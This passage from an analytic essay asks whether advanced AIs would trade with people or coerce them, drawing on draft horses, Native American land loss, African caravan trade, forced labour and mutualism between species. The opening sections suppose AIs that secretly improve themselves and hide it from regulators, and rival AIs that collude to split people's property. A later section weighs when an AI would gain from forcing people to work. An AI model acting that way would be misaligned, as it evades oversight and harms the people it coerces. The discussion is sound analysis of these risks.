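Salib and Goldstein's rules against self-improvement and work on weapons are meant to keep AIs from becoming too powerful to govern. To help enforce them, regulators could require AIs to hand over copies of their weights. Ordinary damages would not be enough to deter violations, because they are based on harm, and an AI that secretly makes itself stronger may not harm anyone at the time. The penalty would have to reflect how much closer the violation brought the AI to being impossible to govern. Salib has also argued that AIs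 may have their own reasons not to improve themselves quickly, since a more capable successor might not share their goals.

These rules work only if a court can still punish the AI, so they could keep a moderately powerful AI from becoming too powerful to punish but could not restrain one that already was. They also require regulators to notice improvements that an AI may want to hide.

People might break the limits before any AI did. A company or country that kept to them would have to trust its rivals to do the same, and those rivals also struggle to make binding commitments. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a state might attack a rival that was about to develop superintelligence, for fear of what the rival could do afterwards. A cap that both could verify would reduce that danger too, but each would have to let the other inspect its data centres.

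### A balance among several AIs

If several AIs were about equally strong, people might be able to play one off against another. If two rival AIs each had 45% of all military power and people had the remaining 10%, neither AI would have a majority alone, but either would have one with people's support. Both would therefore have a reason to offer people good terms. If one AI had 60%, people's support would be worth much less, because it would not change which AI had a majority.

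In a real war, unlike a vote, an ally with 10% of the power might not be worth much. The two AIs could also agree to divide people's property between themselves instead of competing for people's support. Goldstein cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of twenty people facing one man with six bullets. The twenty could overpower him, but only if they can coordinate. Goldstein suggests building AIs that think in very different ways, which would make it harder for them to act together, and giving each a strong attachment to a particular country.

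AIs might nevertheless be much better than people at making binding promises to each other. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes AIs that restrict their own future choices in ways that other AIs can verify. For example, an AI might hand its remaining decisions to a successor built to keep the deal, or two AIs might use a server they both trust to check that each has committed itself. Acemoglu's dictator cannot make commitments like these. If such methods worked well, AIs could settle their disputes without fighting, and people would lose the advantage of having rival AIs to choose between.

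The same methods could in principle let an AI bind itself to a bargain with people. But people would have to confirm that the AI could not undo the restriction. They would probably need a rival AI to check this, and the two AIs could collude and split whatever the first later took from people.

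## What the replacement of draft animals shows

Working horses depended entirely on a stronger party and could not enforce a bargain with it. In the half-century after 1910, engines took over nearly all of their work in the United States and Britain. People who worry about automation have long asked whether machines could replace human workers in the same way.

The best-known version of the comparison comes from the economist Wassily Leontief. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, pointed out that the usual measure of productivity gives an absurd result for horses. If farms bring in the same harvest with fewer horses each year, output per horse rises even as horses become a worse buy relative to tractors. Rising output per worker would therefore be poor evidence that AI was not replacing people. Conversable Economist (2016) quotes a 1982 passage in which Leontief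 doubted that human labour would remain the principal factor of production. Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints a later passage in which he predicted that labour's importance would shrink as the horse's had when tractors arrived.

*Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) compares human workers with horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as the telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railways replaced the stagecoach. Anyone who predicted the horse's future from that record would have been badly wrong, so the fact that people have always found new work before is little reassurance.

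### How far the numbers fell

The economic historians Olmstead and Rhode (2001) trace the decline of draft animals in the United States in *Reshaping the Landscape*. Farms had 26.7 million horses and mules at the peak in 1918. By 1960 they had about 3 million, along with more than 4.5 million tractors. Horses in cities and mines declined first. The number of horses off farms fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925, when only 7% of farms had a tractor.

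The number of working horses in Britain peaked earlier, at 3.25 million in 1901, according to Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms*, as quoted in Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. Clark writes of England, but the working-animal charity SPANA gives the same figure for Britain. A horse census found 1.88 million in 1924 and 1.25 million in 1934, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Fewer Horses* (1935).

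British towns also lost their horses faster than farms did. Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census* lists about 1.5 million horses on farms in 1901 and 0.93 million in 1931, a fall of less than two-fifths. If the rest of Britain's horses were off farms, their number fell by about four-fifths over the same period, from about 1.7 million to roughly 0.3 million.

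Horses had themselves replaced oxen. England had just over 200,000 working oxen in 1774, according to SPANA, and by 1840 horses had taken over almost all of their work.

### What a team cost

A mature farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. Between 1880 and 1920, American farm animals ate the crops from about 22% of all harvested cropland, and those in cities and mines took another 5%. The animals also needed care every day, whether or not they worked. Estimates that Olmstead and Rhode cite imply that this took nearly 60 hours a year for each animal around 1918. When the animals worked, they needed a driver, who could cover more ground in an hour with a tractor.

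Olmstead and Rhode give national totals, not accounts for single farms. Dividing those totals by the 4.5 million tractors in use by 1960 gives a rough average of about five animals replaced per tractor.

| Yearly cost | Five horses or mules | One tractor |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | Crops from 15 acres | None |
| Fuel, repairs and replacement | Not counted | $490 |
| Care or maintenance | 320 hours | At least 20 hours |
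| Extra time in the fields | 470 hours | None |

The $490 comes from 1955, when farmers spent $2.2 billion on tractors, half of it on fuel and lubricants. The hours are based on the more cautious of Olmstead and Rhode's two estimates of how much labour tractors saved. Suppose the feed from one acre would sell for *R* dollars and an hour of the farmer's time is worth *w* dollars. The tractor is cheaper if

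15*R* + 770*w* > 490

If the farmer's time were worth nothing, the feed from each acre would have to sell for more than $33 to justify the tractor. But if an hour were worth more than about 64 cents, the farmer would do better with the tractor even if the horses ate nothing. At about 32 cents an hour, the time saved would cover half the cost of the tractor, and the feed would have to sell for about $16 an acre to cover the rest.

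This is an average across very different farms. It leaves out the cost of horses, harness and vets, and including it would make the team look worse. It also assumes that the farm has enough work for the tractor. Small farms often didn't, which is one reason larger farms adopted tractors first. Between 1915 and 1922, 40% or more of tractor owners did some work for other farmers, and those with small farms were far more likely to do so.

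About two-thirds of the labour that American farmers saved by replacing draft animals had gone into keeping the animals fed and healthy, and one-third into working with them. Compared with 1917–1921, farms in 1944 spent 1.1 billion fewer hours a year growing feed, 760 million fewer caring for animals and 940 million fewer on field work. Farmers also freed up land, as horses and mules needed 93 million acres of crops in 1915 but only 5 million by 1960. These figures measure what farmers saved rather than why each of them switched, so they are only a rough guide to how much each burden contributed to the decline in draft animals.

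If an AI hired people, their upkeep would correspond to a horse's feed, and overhead to the driver's time. Care has no close equivalent because adults look after themselves, which is an advantage people have over horses. But the 64-cent threshold shows that the cost of directing and looking after workers can be enough to end their employment, however little it costs to feed them.

### Why the change took decades

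The share of American farms with a tractor rose from 3.6% in 1920 to 23% in 1940 and 72% in 1959. Early tractors could plough but couldn't cultivate a field of growing crops, so most farmers who bought one kept some horses. In 1940, four-fifths of farms with tractors still had horses or mules.

For a while, horses kept the jobs that tractors did worst, as the theory of comparative advantage would suggest. Then manufacturers made tractors better at those jobs too. The Farmall of 1924 could work between rows of growing crops, and rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced on its new models in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses. If tractors had improved only at ploughing, horses would still have had plenty of work.

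Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, disagreed with the many economists who thought farmers had been strangely slow to switch to tractors. They built a model in which farmers can freely rent land, horses and tractors and always choose the most profitable mix. With actual prices, wages and tractor quality, the model closely matched the spread of tractors between 1910 and 1960. They didn't need to assume that farmers were short of credit or information.

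Wages partly explain the timing of the switch from horses to tractors. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half over the next four years and then doubled between 1940 and 1950, which made horses expensive to use because they needed so much labour. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. Improvements in tractors seem to have mattered even more. Tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, and with quality held at its 1910 level, the model predicts far too few tractors in every decade.

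Tractors also became cheaper, mostly before the mid-1920s. In January 1922 Henry Ford cut the price of the best-selling Fordson from $625 to $395. Tractors at the time lost about 14% of their value each year, so the cut saved a buyer roughly $33 a year in depreciation, not counting interest.

Horses also became cheaper. By 1925 the real price of a mature horse was less than half what it had been in 1915. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this delayed the switch to tractors, especially in the South, where farmers could buy horses cheaply as northern farms and cities got rid of theirs. But in Manuelli and Seshadri's model, holding horse prices at their 1910 level hardly changed the number of tractors, because the price of a horse was a small part of the cost of using it.

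The two findings are compatible, since the model covers the whole country and a delay in one region could largely disappear in the total. Both suggest that price cuts could not have kept horses in use for long. The price of a horse reflects the value of its work after the buyer has paid for feed and labour, and even a free horse needs feed and a driver. People who offer to work for less have the same problem, because a pay cut reduces neither the cost of their food nor the AI's overhead in dealing with them.

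### Feed, stables and time

Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that food can't have been the important resource, because calories became cheaper over time. He thinks urban land for stables and the human time needed to raise and look after horses became scarce instead.

Smith is right that human time mattered. In the farm example, the time saved could justify the tractor by itself at any wage above about 64 cents an hour. The effect of urban land is harder to judge. Horses disappeared early from towns, which fits Smith's explanation, but they could also have disappeared early because vans and buses improved sooner than tractors. In any case, city stables can't explain most of the American decline, because by 1920 only about one horse or mule in thirteen lived off farms.

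Smith is less convincing about feed, which Olmstead and Rhode describe as the main expense of using animals. They also argue that tractors helped make feed cheap by freeing land that had fed horses and by raising farm output. Cheap feed was therefore partly a result of replacing horses, so it doesn't show that the cost of feed had been unimportant to the farmers who replaced them.

Smith compares people's need for energy to horses' need for land and care. But his account of horses also fits the problem of overhead, since horses were replaced partly because they took up too much human time.

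### Fewer foals

Horse numbers fell mainly because breeders stopped replacing the animals that died. Olmstead and Rhode track the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one. When this ratio fell permanently by 10%, the number of young foals relative to the total stock fell by about 7–9%. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks in the mid-1920s was typically less than a third of what it had been a decade earlier. By 1931 the Department of Agriculture was warning that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to maintain the population.

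Breeders had in effect decided the horse's future well before most farmers bought a tractor. Animals already at work stayed in use, and their average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935. In the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15–30% of farmers' new investment in pulling power, but they still supplied 60% of the power on farms in 1930.

Some owners sold their animals on. Caterpillar's dealers in California took horses as part payment for tractors and shipped them to the South, which kept the horses from competing with tractors locally. Slaughter was less common than people often assume. Federally inspected meat plants slaughtered 19,000, or 6%, of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940. The share rose after the war but never reached half. These figures leave out animals that went to other kinds of plant. Still, many farmers seem to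 have kept old horses out of affection, and Olmstead and Rhode think this slowed the switch to tractors.

Draft animals lasted longest in the poorer South and the mountainous West. In 1954 about a third of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had horses or mules and no tractor, compared with fewer than 5% in the states around the Great Lakes. By 1969 only a fifth of farms in those four southern states still had horses or mules, about the national average, but two-fifths of farms in the Mountain states did. Poverty had delayed the change in the South, while rough ground and ranch work probably gave horses a more lasting advantage in the West.

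Horses have also survived where people enjoy their company. The number of thoroughbreds in Britain rose slightly between 1924 and 1934, from 16,990 to 17,423, while the total number of horses fell by a third. According to Philip (2024), in *Predictions the motorcar will cease to exist in 100 years?*, the United Kingdom now has around 850,000 horses. Austen (2024), in *Changes through the ages*, says people keep them purely for leisure and sport. In the United States, a survey in January 1999 counted 5.3 million horses, including 3.2 million on farms, more than farms had in 1960. Almost all were kept for recreation.

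The number of horses in America recovered without horses becoming useful again as workers. People liked them and could afford to keep them. This supports the idea that even mild goodwill from AI towards people could matter more than the value of their work. But the owners still decided how many horses to keep and how those horses lived.

### How much people resemble horses

A horse's owner decided whether it worked, what it ate, whether it bred and when it died. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the theory of comparative advantage never applied to horses because they couldn't refuse. The trades were all between people. Farmers sold horses and bought tractors or hired them from neighbours, presumably because they expected to gain. The history therefore shows what happens to a worker whose output falls below its cost when someone else makes the decisions, not how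 voluntary trade breaks down.

Leontief said in 1979 that human beings are not horses, since they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. Brynjolfsson and McAfee were therefore a little unfair when they later wrote that he had missed important differences between people and horses. They add that people can revolt and can own capital. Their example is Alaska, whose voters approved a fund that invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. In 2014 each eligible resident received $1,884.

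People without much property would have to rely mostly on their votes. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has generally owned little more than 5% of total wealth in every known society. Votes and revolts have so far worked against governments run by other people, who needed taxpayers and soldiers. An AI that needed neither could more easily ignore votes and revolts.

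A commenter on Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2007), which discussed Clark's horses, argued that horses also differ from people in that they can learn only a narrow range of jobs and don't protest when their owners sell them to the glue factory. The reviewer replied that nobody knows how adaptable people can become. Retraining has helped workers when machines took over particular tasks. It helps much less against an AI that can also learn the new job, just as horses' remaining jobs protected them only until tractors could do those too.

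Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect people to keep some work because customers want human company, for example from a teacher or the staff of a favourite restaurant. Horses have kept a place in sport for a similar reason. But this demand comes from people, and it supports wages only if those people have money to spend.

Of the differences between horses and people, writers on AI may most often overlook who controls births. When horses lost their value, breeders produced fewer of them, and within a few decades the population had shrunk to match the work available. People decide for themselves whether to have children, and they live much longer than horses. A collapse in the value of human work would therefore leave billions of people needing another source of income.

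How closely people's situation resembled that of draft horses would depend mostly on who controlled the things people needed. The resemblance would be closest if a single AI or a small group of owners held the land, food and energy, and could decide who worked, who had children and who could leave. It would be much weaker if most people owned land or shares, could still change the law by voting, and could turn down work without starving. A family with its own farm could then live reasonably well even if no AI wanted to hire them, as long as nobody strong enough to take the farm did so.

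## Trade and coercion between very unequal parties

Native American nations owned land, bargained over it, signed treaties and fought wars. For decades the United States found it cheaper to pay them than to attack them, but they still lost most of their land. People on both sides of the debate about AI cite this history, because settlers traded with Native Americans on a large scale and also took an enormous amount from them.

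### Buying land and seizing it

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, tried to explain why settlers mostly bought land at first and later mostly fought for it. They adapted the economic theory of legal disputes, in which two sides settle if both expect to do better than at trial. When settlers and a Native American nation claimed the same land, each could press its claim or drop it. If both pressed, they had to agree on terms or fight. According to The American Conservative's account of the model, better weapons reduce a side's expected losses from fighting and so make fighting more likely, while land rights that other tribes recognise make bargaining easier.

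Suppose the land is worth 100 to either side. The settlers think they have an 80% chance of winning a war that would cost them 50, so fighting is worth 30 to them and they will pay up to 70 to buy the land instead. The nation thinks it has a 50% chance of winning and that a war would cost it 10, so fighting is worth 40 to it and it will sell for 40 or more. Now suppose taxpayers start to fund an army, which reduces the settlers' own cost of war from 50 to 10.

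| | Settlers bear the full cost | Taxpayers bear 40 of it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fighting to the settlers | 30 | 70 |
| Most the settlers will pay | 70 | 30 |
| Least the nation will accept | 40 | 40 |

The two sides can agree on a price in the first case but go to war in the second, even though the war is as destructive as before.

Anderson and McChesney thought something like this had happened. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. After the army grew during the Civil War, battles became much more frequent and treaties stopped. *Raid or Trade?*, the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of their article, puts the end of the mostly peaceful period at about 1830.

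The article attributes much of the change to the standing army. Settlers who had to fight for land themselves, or with a local militia, had good reason to negotiate. A standing army passed the cost to taxpayers. It also created professional soldiers "whose personal welfare increases with warfare", in a passage quoted in *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, an Independent Institute polemic against federal policy. But the army is probably only part of the explanation. Accounts of the theory disagree about whether the army dates from the 1840s or 1865, and federal troops had already marched the Cherokee out of Georgia in the 1830s.

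In *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, Carlos, Feir and Redish describe a longer decline in Native American bargaining power. In 1790 the federal government had little money and no standing army, and it feared an invasion from Canada. Native American nations could ally with a European power. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war on behalf of a few intruders would cost other Americans a thousand times what the intruders' settlements were worth.

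These advantages did not last. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and settlers who had occupied land illegally won the right to buy it. Between 1823 and 1832 the Supreme Court reduced the nations from sovereign owners to "domestic dependent" nations. The law also let them sell land only to the federal government, so they could not look for a better offer. Congress stopped making treaties with them in 1871.

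Carlos and colleagues found that even a sparse settler population in one county made Native Americans more likely to lose land in the next one. They cite the political scientist Arthur Spirling, who found that the language of the agreements grew harsher over the century. The growing demand for land might have helped its owners get a better price if their property rights had been secure. But the nations could withhold their land only as long as they could defend it, and that became harder as more people wanted it.

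### What a treaty was worth

Even a peaceful sale can depend on force. If the nation in the example agreed with the settlers about the odds, it would sell for as little as 10. There would then be no war, but the army would still cut the most the settlers would pay from 70 to 30. In *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) concluded from a study of treaties that the government used its military superiority to pay less for land.

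In *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) object to treating raid and trade as alternatives, because settlers often used violence before they made an offer. In their model, settlers first decide how much violence to use, and the Native nation decides how much to resist. Violence here includes threats and settling in ways that drive away game and spread disease. The settlers then name a price, and they go to war if the nation refuses it.

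Settlers in this model use violence to lower the price, and they use more of it when resistance is difficult. Outside supporters who make resistance easier therefore reduce the violence and raise the price. A nation that depends more on the settlers' economy is less likely to face outright seizure, because it will accept a smaller offer. By the same logic, if people came to depend on goods that only an AI could make, peace would be more likely, but on worse terms for them.

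In 1835 a group of Cherokee signed away the Nation's land in Georgia in a treaty that was invalid under both Cherokee and American law. The US government enforced it anyway. Because some treaties were barely agreements, a count of treaties makes the early nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was.

Sellers also had to trust the government to pay them later. In 1851 the Santee Sioux sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1.41 million, or about 6 cents an acre, when the government's usual minimum price for public land was $1.25 an acre. According to the Independent Institute, the government then broke its promise to pay. By then the Sioux had already sold the land and had little left to withhold. After a crop failure in 1862, they fought a short war to get the land back and lost.

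In the same year as the Santee sale, more than 100 nations in California signed treaties in which they gave up about 66.5 million acres and reserved 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost their land without compensation. A senator from California argued that once miners wanted the reserved land, the whole army couldn't keep them out. A government may be unable to keep a promise that its own citizens want to break. Similarly, an AI that made a deal with people might be unable to keep it if other AIs wanted to break it.

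### Why furs were different

Merchants who wanted furs needed Native Americans to hunt the animals and prepare the pelts, but farmers who wanted land needed them to leave. The fur and deerskin trades lasted for generations. For a time, Massachusetts recognized wampum, shell beads made by Native Americans, as legal currency.

Hunters who supplied the English Hudson's Bay Company could withhold the next winter's furs or take them to another buyer. *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (Carlos and Lewis, 2010) shows that the company paid more for furs when it had to compete with French traders. The hunters had this bargaining power because they had skills and knowledge that the merchants lacked, and because the merchants competed with each other.

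But selling furs or skins did not protect anyone's land. The Cherokee supplied British merchants with deerskins for much of the eighteenth century and still lost their land in Georgia. In the debate about AI, the fur trade is therefore good evidence that a stronger party will pay for work it can't easily do itself, but poor evidence that it will respect the workers' property.

The area around the Bay of Fundy, in what is now eastern Canada, was an exception. French settlers known as Acadians lived there peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century, until British forces deported most of the Acadians in 1755. The Acadians farmed mainly tidal marshes that they had drained themselves, so they took little land that the Mi'kmaq used. An AI that got its energy from deserts might likewise live peacefully beside humans for as long as the deserts met its needs.

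### Trading with bandits

Goods that nobody has produced yet are harder to steal than land. In *Trading with Bandits*, Leeson (2007) argues that villagers in west central Africa used this fact to protect themselves in the second half of the nineteenth century. They supplied ivory, beeswax and wild rubber to travelling middlemen, who sold the goods on the coast.

A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. The middlemen also controlled the supply of guns, so they could often rob a village and get away. The usual penalty for cheating is to refuse any further trade, but that was no use against people who could come back and rob the village again.

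In Leeson's model, villagers first choose how much to produce. A caravan then chooses whether to stay home, trade or plunder. If the villagers produce a surplus to sell, the caravan steals it. The villagers therefore produce only what they need, the caravan has no reason to come, and both sides lose the gains from trade.

Credit solved this problem. The middlemen paid in advance with goods that villagers used up quickly, such as cloth, tobacco and alcohol, so there was little to take back. They returned months or even years later to collect the rubber they had paid for. Until then it stayed in the forest, where the middlemen could not steal it without gathering it themselves.

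Suppose a caravan can earn 10 by staying at home, 5 by plundering a village that has little, and 20 by trading. It has to wait for the 20, so it values that gain at only a fraction *d* of the same gain now. It will trade on credit if

20 × *d* > 10

A caravan therefore trades if its patience, *d*, is above 0.5, and otherwise stays at home. But if the village also has cattle that would raise the takings from plunder to 15, the caravan trades only if *d* is above 0.75, and otherwise comes to plunder.

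Villages that kept their wealth in livestock or slaves were exposed in this way, and Leeson argues that they responded by charging visiting traders a tribute. A caravan with a *d* of 0.9 would value trade at 18 and plunder at 15, so it would pay up to 3 for permission to trade. This income helped make up for what the villages lost to less patient caravans.

Debt also gave middlemen a reason to keep villagers alive and to deter other caravans from attacking them. The two sides were still unequal, and one trader took ten men and ten goats from a chief who couldn't repay him. But the system supported a lot of trade. By the end of the century, Angola was exporting almost $4 million worth of goods a year from the remote interior. One traveller complained that some villagers had so much cloth they would sell nothing or asked more than he could afford.

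The villagers were protected because they could withhold ivory and rubber they had not yet gathered. This works only if the stronger side wants the weaker side's future output and can't get it more cheaply some other way. If the middlemen had found a cheaper source of rubber and the gain from trade had fallen from 20 to 8, the caravans would not have traded. They would have robbed the villages that had cattle and left the poor ones alone.

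People could likewise withhold repairs from an AI until it had paid. They could not protect land or power stations this way, because these, like cattle, already exist and can be seized. The method also fails if the stronger side wants the people themselves. Travellers rarely mention middlemen giving credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a more important export. Such reports became common as ivory, rubber and wax replaced slaves.

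### When force is cheaper than wages

Leeson's middlemen came and went, but a stronger party that stays can force people to produce. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as a private possession from 1885 to 1908, his agents and licensed companies demanded quotas of wild rubber from villages. They took hostages, often women, and held them until the men delivered the rubber. Villagers could no longer protect themselves by leaving the rubber in the forest, because they could be forced to collect it.

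In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky model an employer who can spend money on force to make a worker's outside option worse, so that the worker accepts a lower wage. Suppose a worker could earn 6 elsewhere. If the employer spends 2 on guards who reduce the value of leaving to 1, the worker accepts a wage of 1 and costs the employer 3 in total instead of 6. The employer gains 3 and the worker loses 5, so together they lose 2, the cost of the guards.

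In the model, the employer pays a wage only when the work succeeds. Workers who put in more effort succeed more often, and the employer would otherwise have to pay them more often, so coercing them saves more. Workers with better outside options put in less effort in this model, so employers coerce them less. Greater demand for what workers produce makes their effort more valuable, so employers coerce them more.

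This helps explain why labour shortages have freed workers in some cases but not in others. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, serfdom declined in the west, but landlords in the east later tightened it. In the model, a shortage of labour increases coercion if it raises the price of what workers produce by more than it improves their outside options. Even if human work were scarce, an AI might still treat people badly if they had nowhere else to go.

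Melissa Dell measured the long-term effects of a system of forced labour in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). From 1573 to 1812, Spain's colonial government made more than 200 indigenous communities send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Dell compared districts on either side of the boundary of this area. Almost two centuries after the system ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25% less than those outside it, and stunted growth among children was about 6 percentage points more common.

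Mine owners also hired free workers, who cost more. The conscripts' labour was valuable, but the state's power kept them from charging its full price. They could withhold their labour only by running away, which meant leaving their communities.

An AI might have less to gain from force than a mine owner did. At the lowest price in the designs-and-repairs example, buying a repair takes the AI only 3.6 seconds. Forcing people to work can't save more than that, and the AI would also have to guard them and put up with careless repairs. If competition among AI owners raised the price to nearly 10 designs, force could save up to 36 seconds, so the AI would have more reason to use force as people's pay rose. Even at the lowest price, force might be worthwhile for an AI that could leave the guarding to a much smaller model.

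### Trade and peace

Salib and Goldstein suggest that the gains from trade may keep the peace within countries as well as between them. Some of the best evidence comes from towns where people of different religions lived side by side.

In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), Saumitra Jha studied South Asian towns that had been medieval trading ports. Muslim merchants there had access to trading networks across the Indian Ocean, which they could withhold and which Hindus could not easily copy or seize. Between 1850 and 1950, these towns were five times less prone to riots between Hindus and Muslims than other towns, even though their populations were more mixed.

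Such protection can disappear if the stronger group learns to do the same work. In *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict* (2019), Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali studied Jewish communities in more than 1,000 German cities. The Catholic ban on lending at interest had given Jews an advantage as moneylenders. After the Reformation, Protestants began to compete with them, and persecution became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones. The change was greater in cities where Jews were already established as moneylenders. People might face a similar situation with an AI that could do more of their work each year.

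Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and paid them to trade for up to seven weeks (*Valuing Peace*, 2019). These voters were roughly 4 to 6 percentage points more likely than a control group to vote for parties that supported the peace process. They were also more aware of the economic risks of conflict and less opposed to concessions.

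Israel is much stronger than the Palestinians, so the trial shows that economic interests can make voters on a stronger side more willing to compromise. But Israelis suffer losses in the conflict, and the assets seem to have worked partly by drawing attention to those losses. An AI that could win without much damage to itself would not face comparable losses.

Most studies of trade and war compare states that can hurt each other badly. The losses these states would suffer in a war already discourage them from fighting, and trade adds to those losses, so it may be hard to tell how much trade alone would discourage war. States may also trade more because they expect to remain at peace.

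Dependence on a particular partner seems to do more to prevent war than trade in general. In *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig studied military conflicts between 1950 and 2000. Two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but more likely to fight if they were open to trade with the rest of the world, because each then depended less on the other. Similarly, an AI that could buy from other AIs would depend less on people.

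### Exchange between species

Some animals and plants exchange food or services without contracts, courts or even language. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites from the skin of larger fish, including predators that could swallow it. It prefers to eat their mucus, which harms them. Redouan Bshary and other biologists have found that client fish with a choice of cleaners tend to go elsewhere after a bad visit. Cleaners also serve these clients before those with only one cleaner within reach. Clients that can't switch chase the cleaner after it bites them.

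Predators rarely eat the cleaner wrasse, even though it is the weaker party. It can withhold only future cleaning, which a predator would lose by eating it. The predator has no other way to remove its parasites, so one small meal is apparently not worth that loss.

Plants and the fungi on their roots trade sugar for phosphorus, and each usually has several partners. In *Reciprocal Rewards Stabilize Cooperation in the Mycorrhizal Symbiosis* (2011), Toby Kiers and colleagues found that plants sent more sugar to the fungi that supplied more phosphorus, and that fungi sent more phosphorus to the roots that supplied more sugar. Either side can withhold its product and trade with another partner, which favours partners that supply more.

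Soybeans can also punish bacteria in their roots that fail to supply them with nitrogen. In an earlier experiment, published in 2003, Kiers and colleagues surrounded some roots with air that contained no nitrogen, so the bacteria had none to supply. The bacteria reproduced only about half as much as usual, apparently because the plant reduced their oxygen supply. The plant is much larger than the bacteria and controls something they need. People could punish an AI this way only if they controlled its chips or electricity and the AI could not take them.

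Evolution shaped these exchanges over very many generations, and none of the partners can deliberately invent a replacement for another. Even so, they give each other up when a substitute appears. For example, soybeans that get plenty of nitrogen from fertiliser form fewer of the root nodules where the bacteria live.

A substitute for what a trading partner supplies can be more dangerous to that partner if it is also food. Black garden ants guard aphids and drink the honeydew they excrete. In *Balancing between Mutualism and Exploitation* (2001), Joachim Offenberg gave ants another source of sugar and found that they ate more of their aphids. The ants now needed less honeydew, which was all the aphids could withhold, and the aphids were still a good source of protein.
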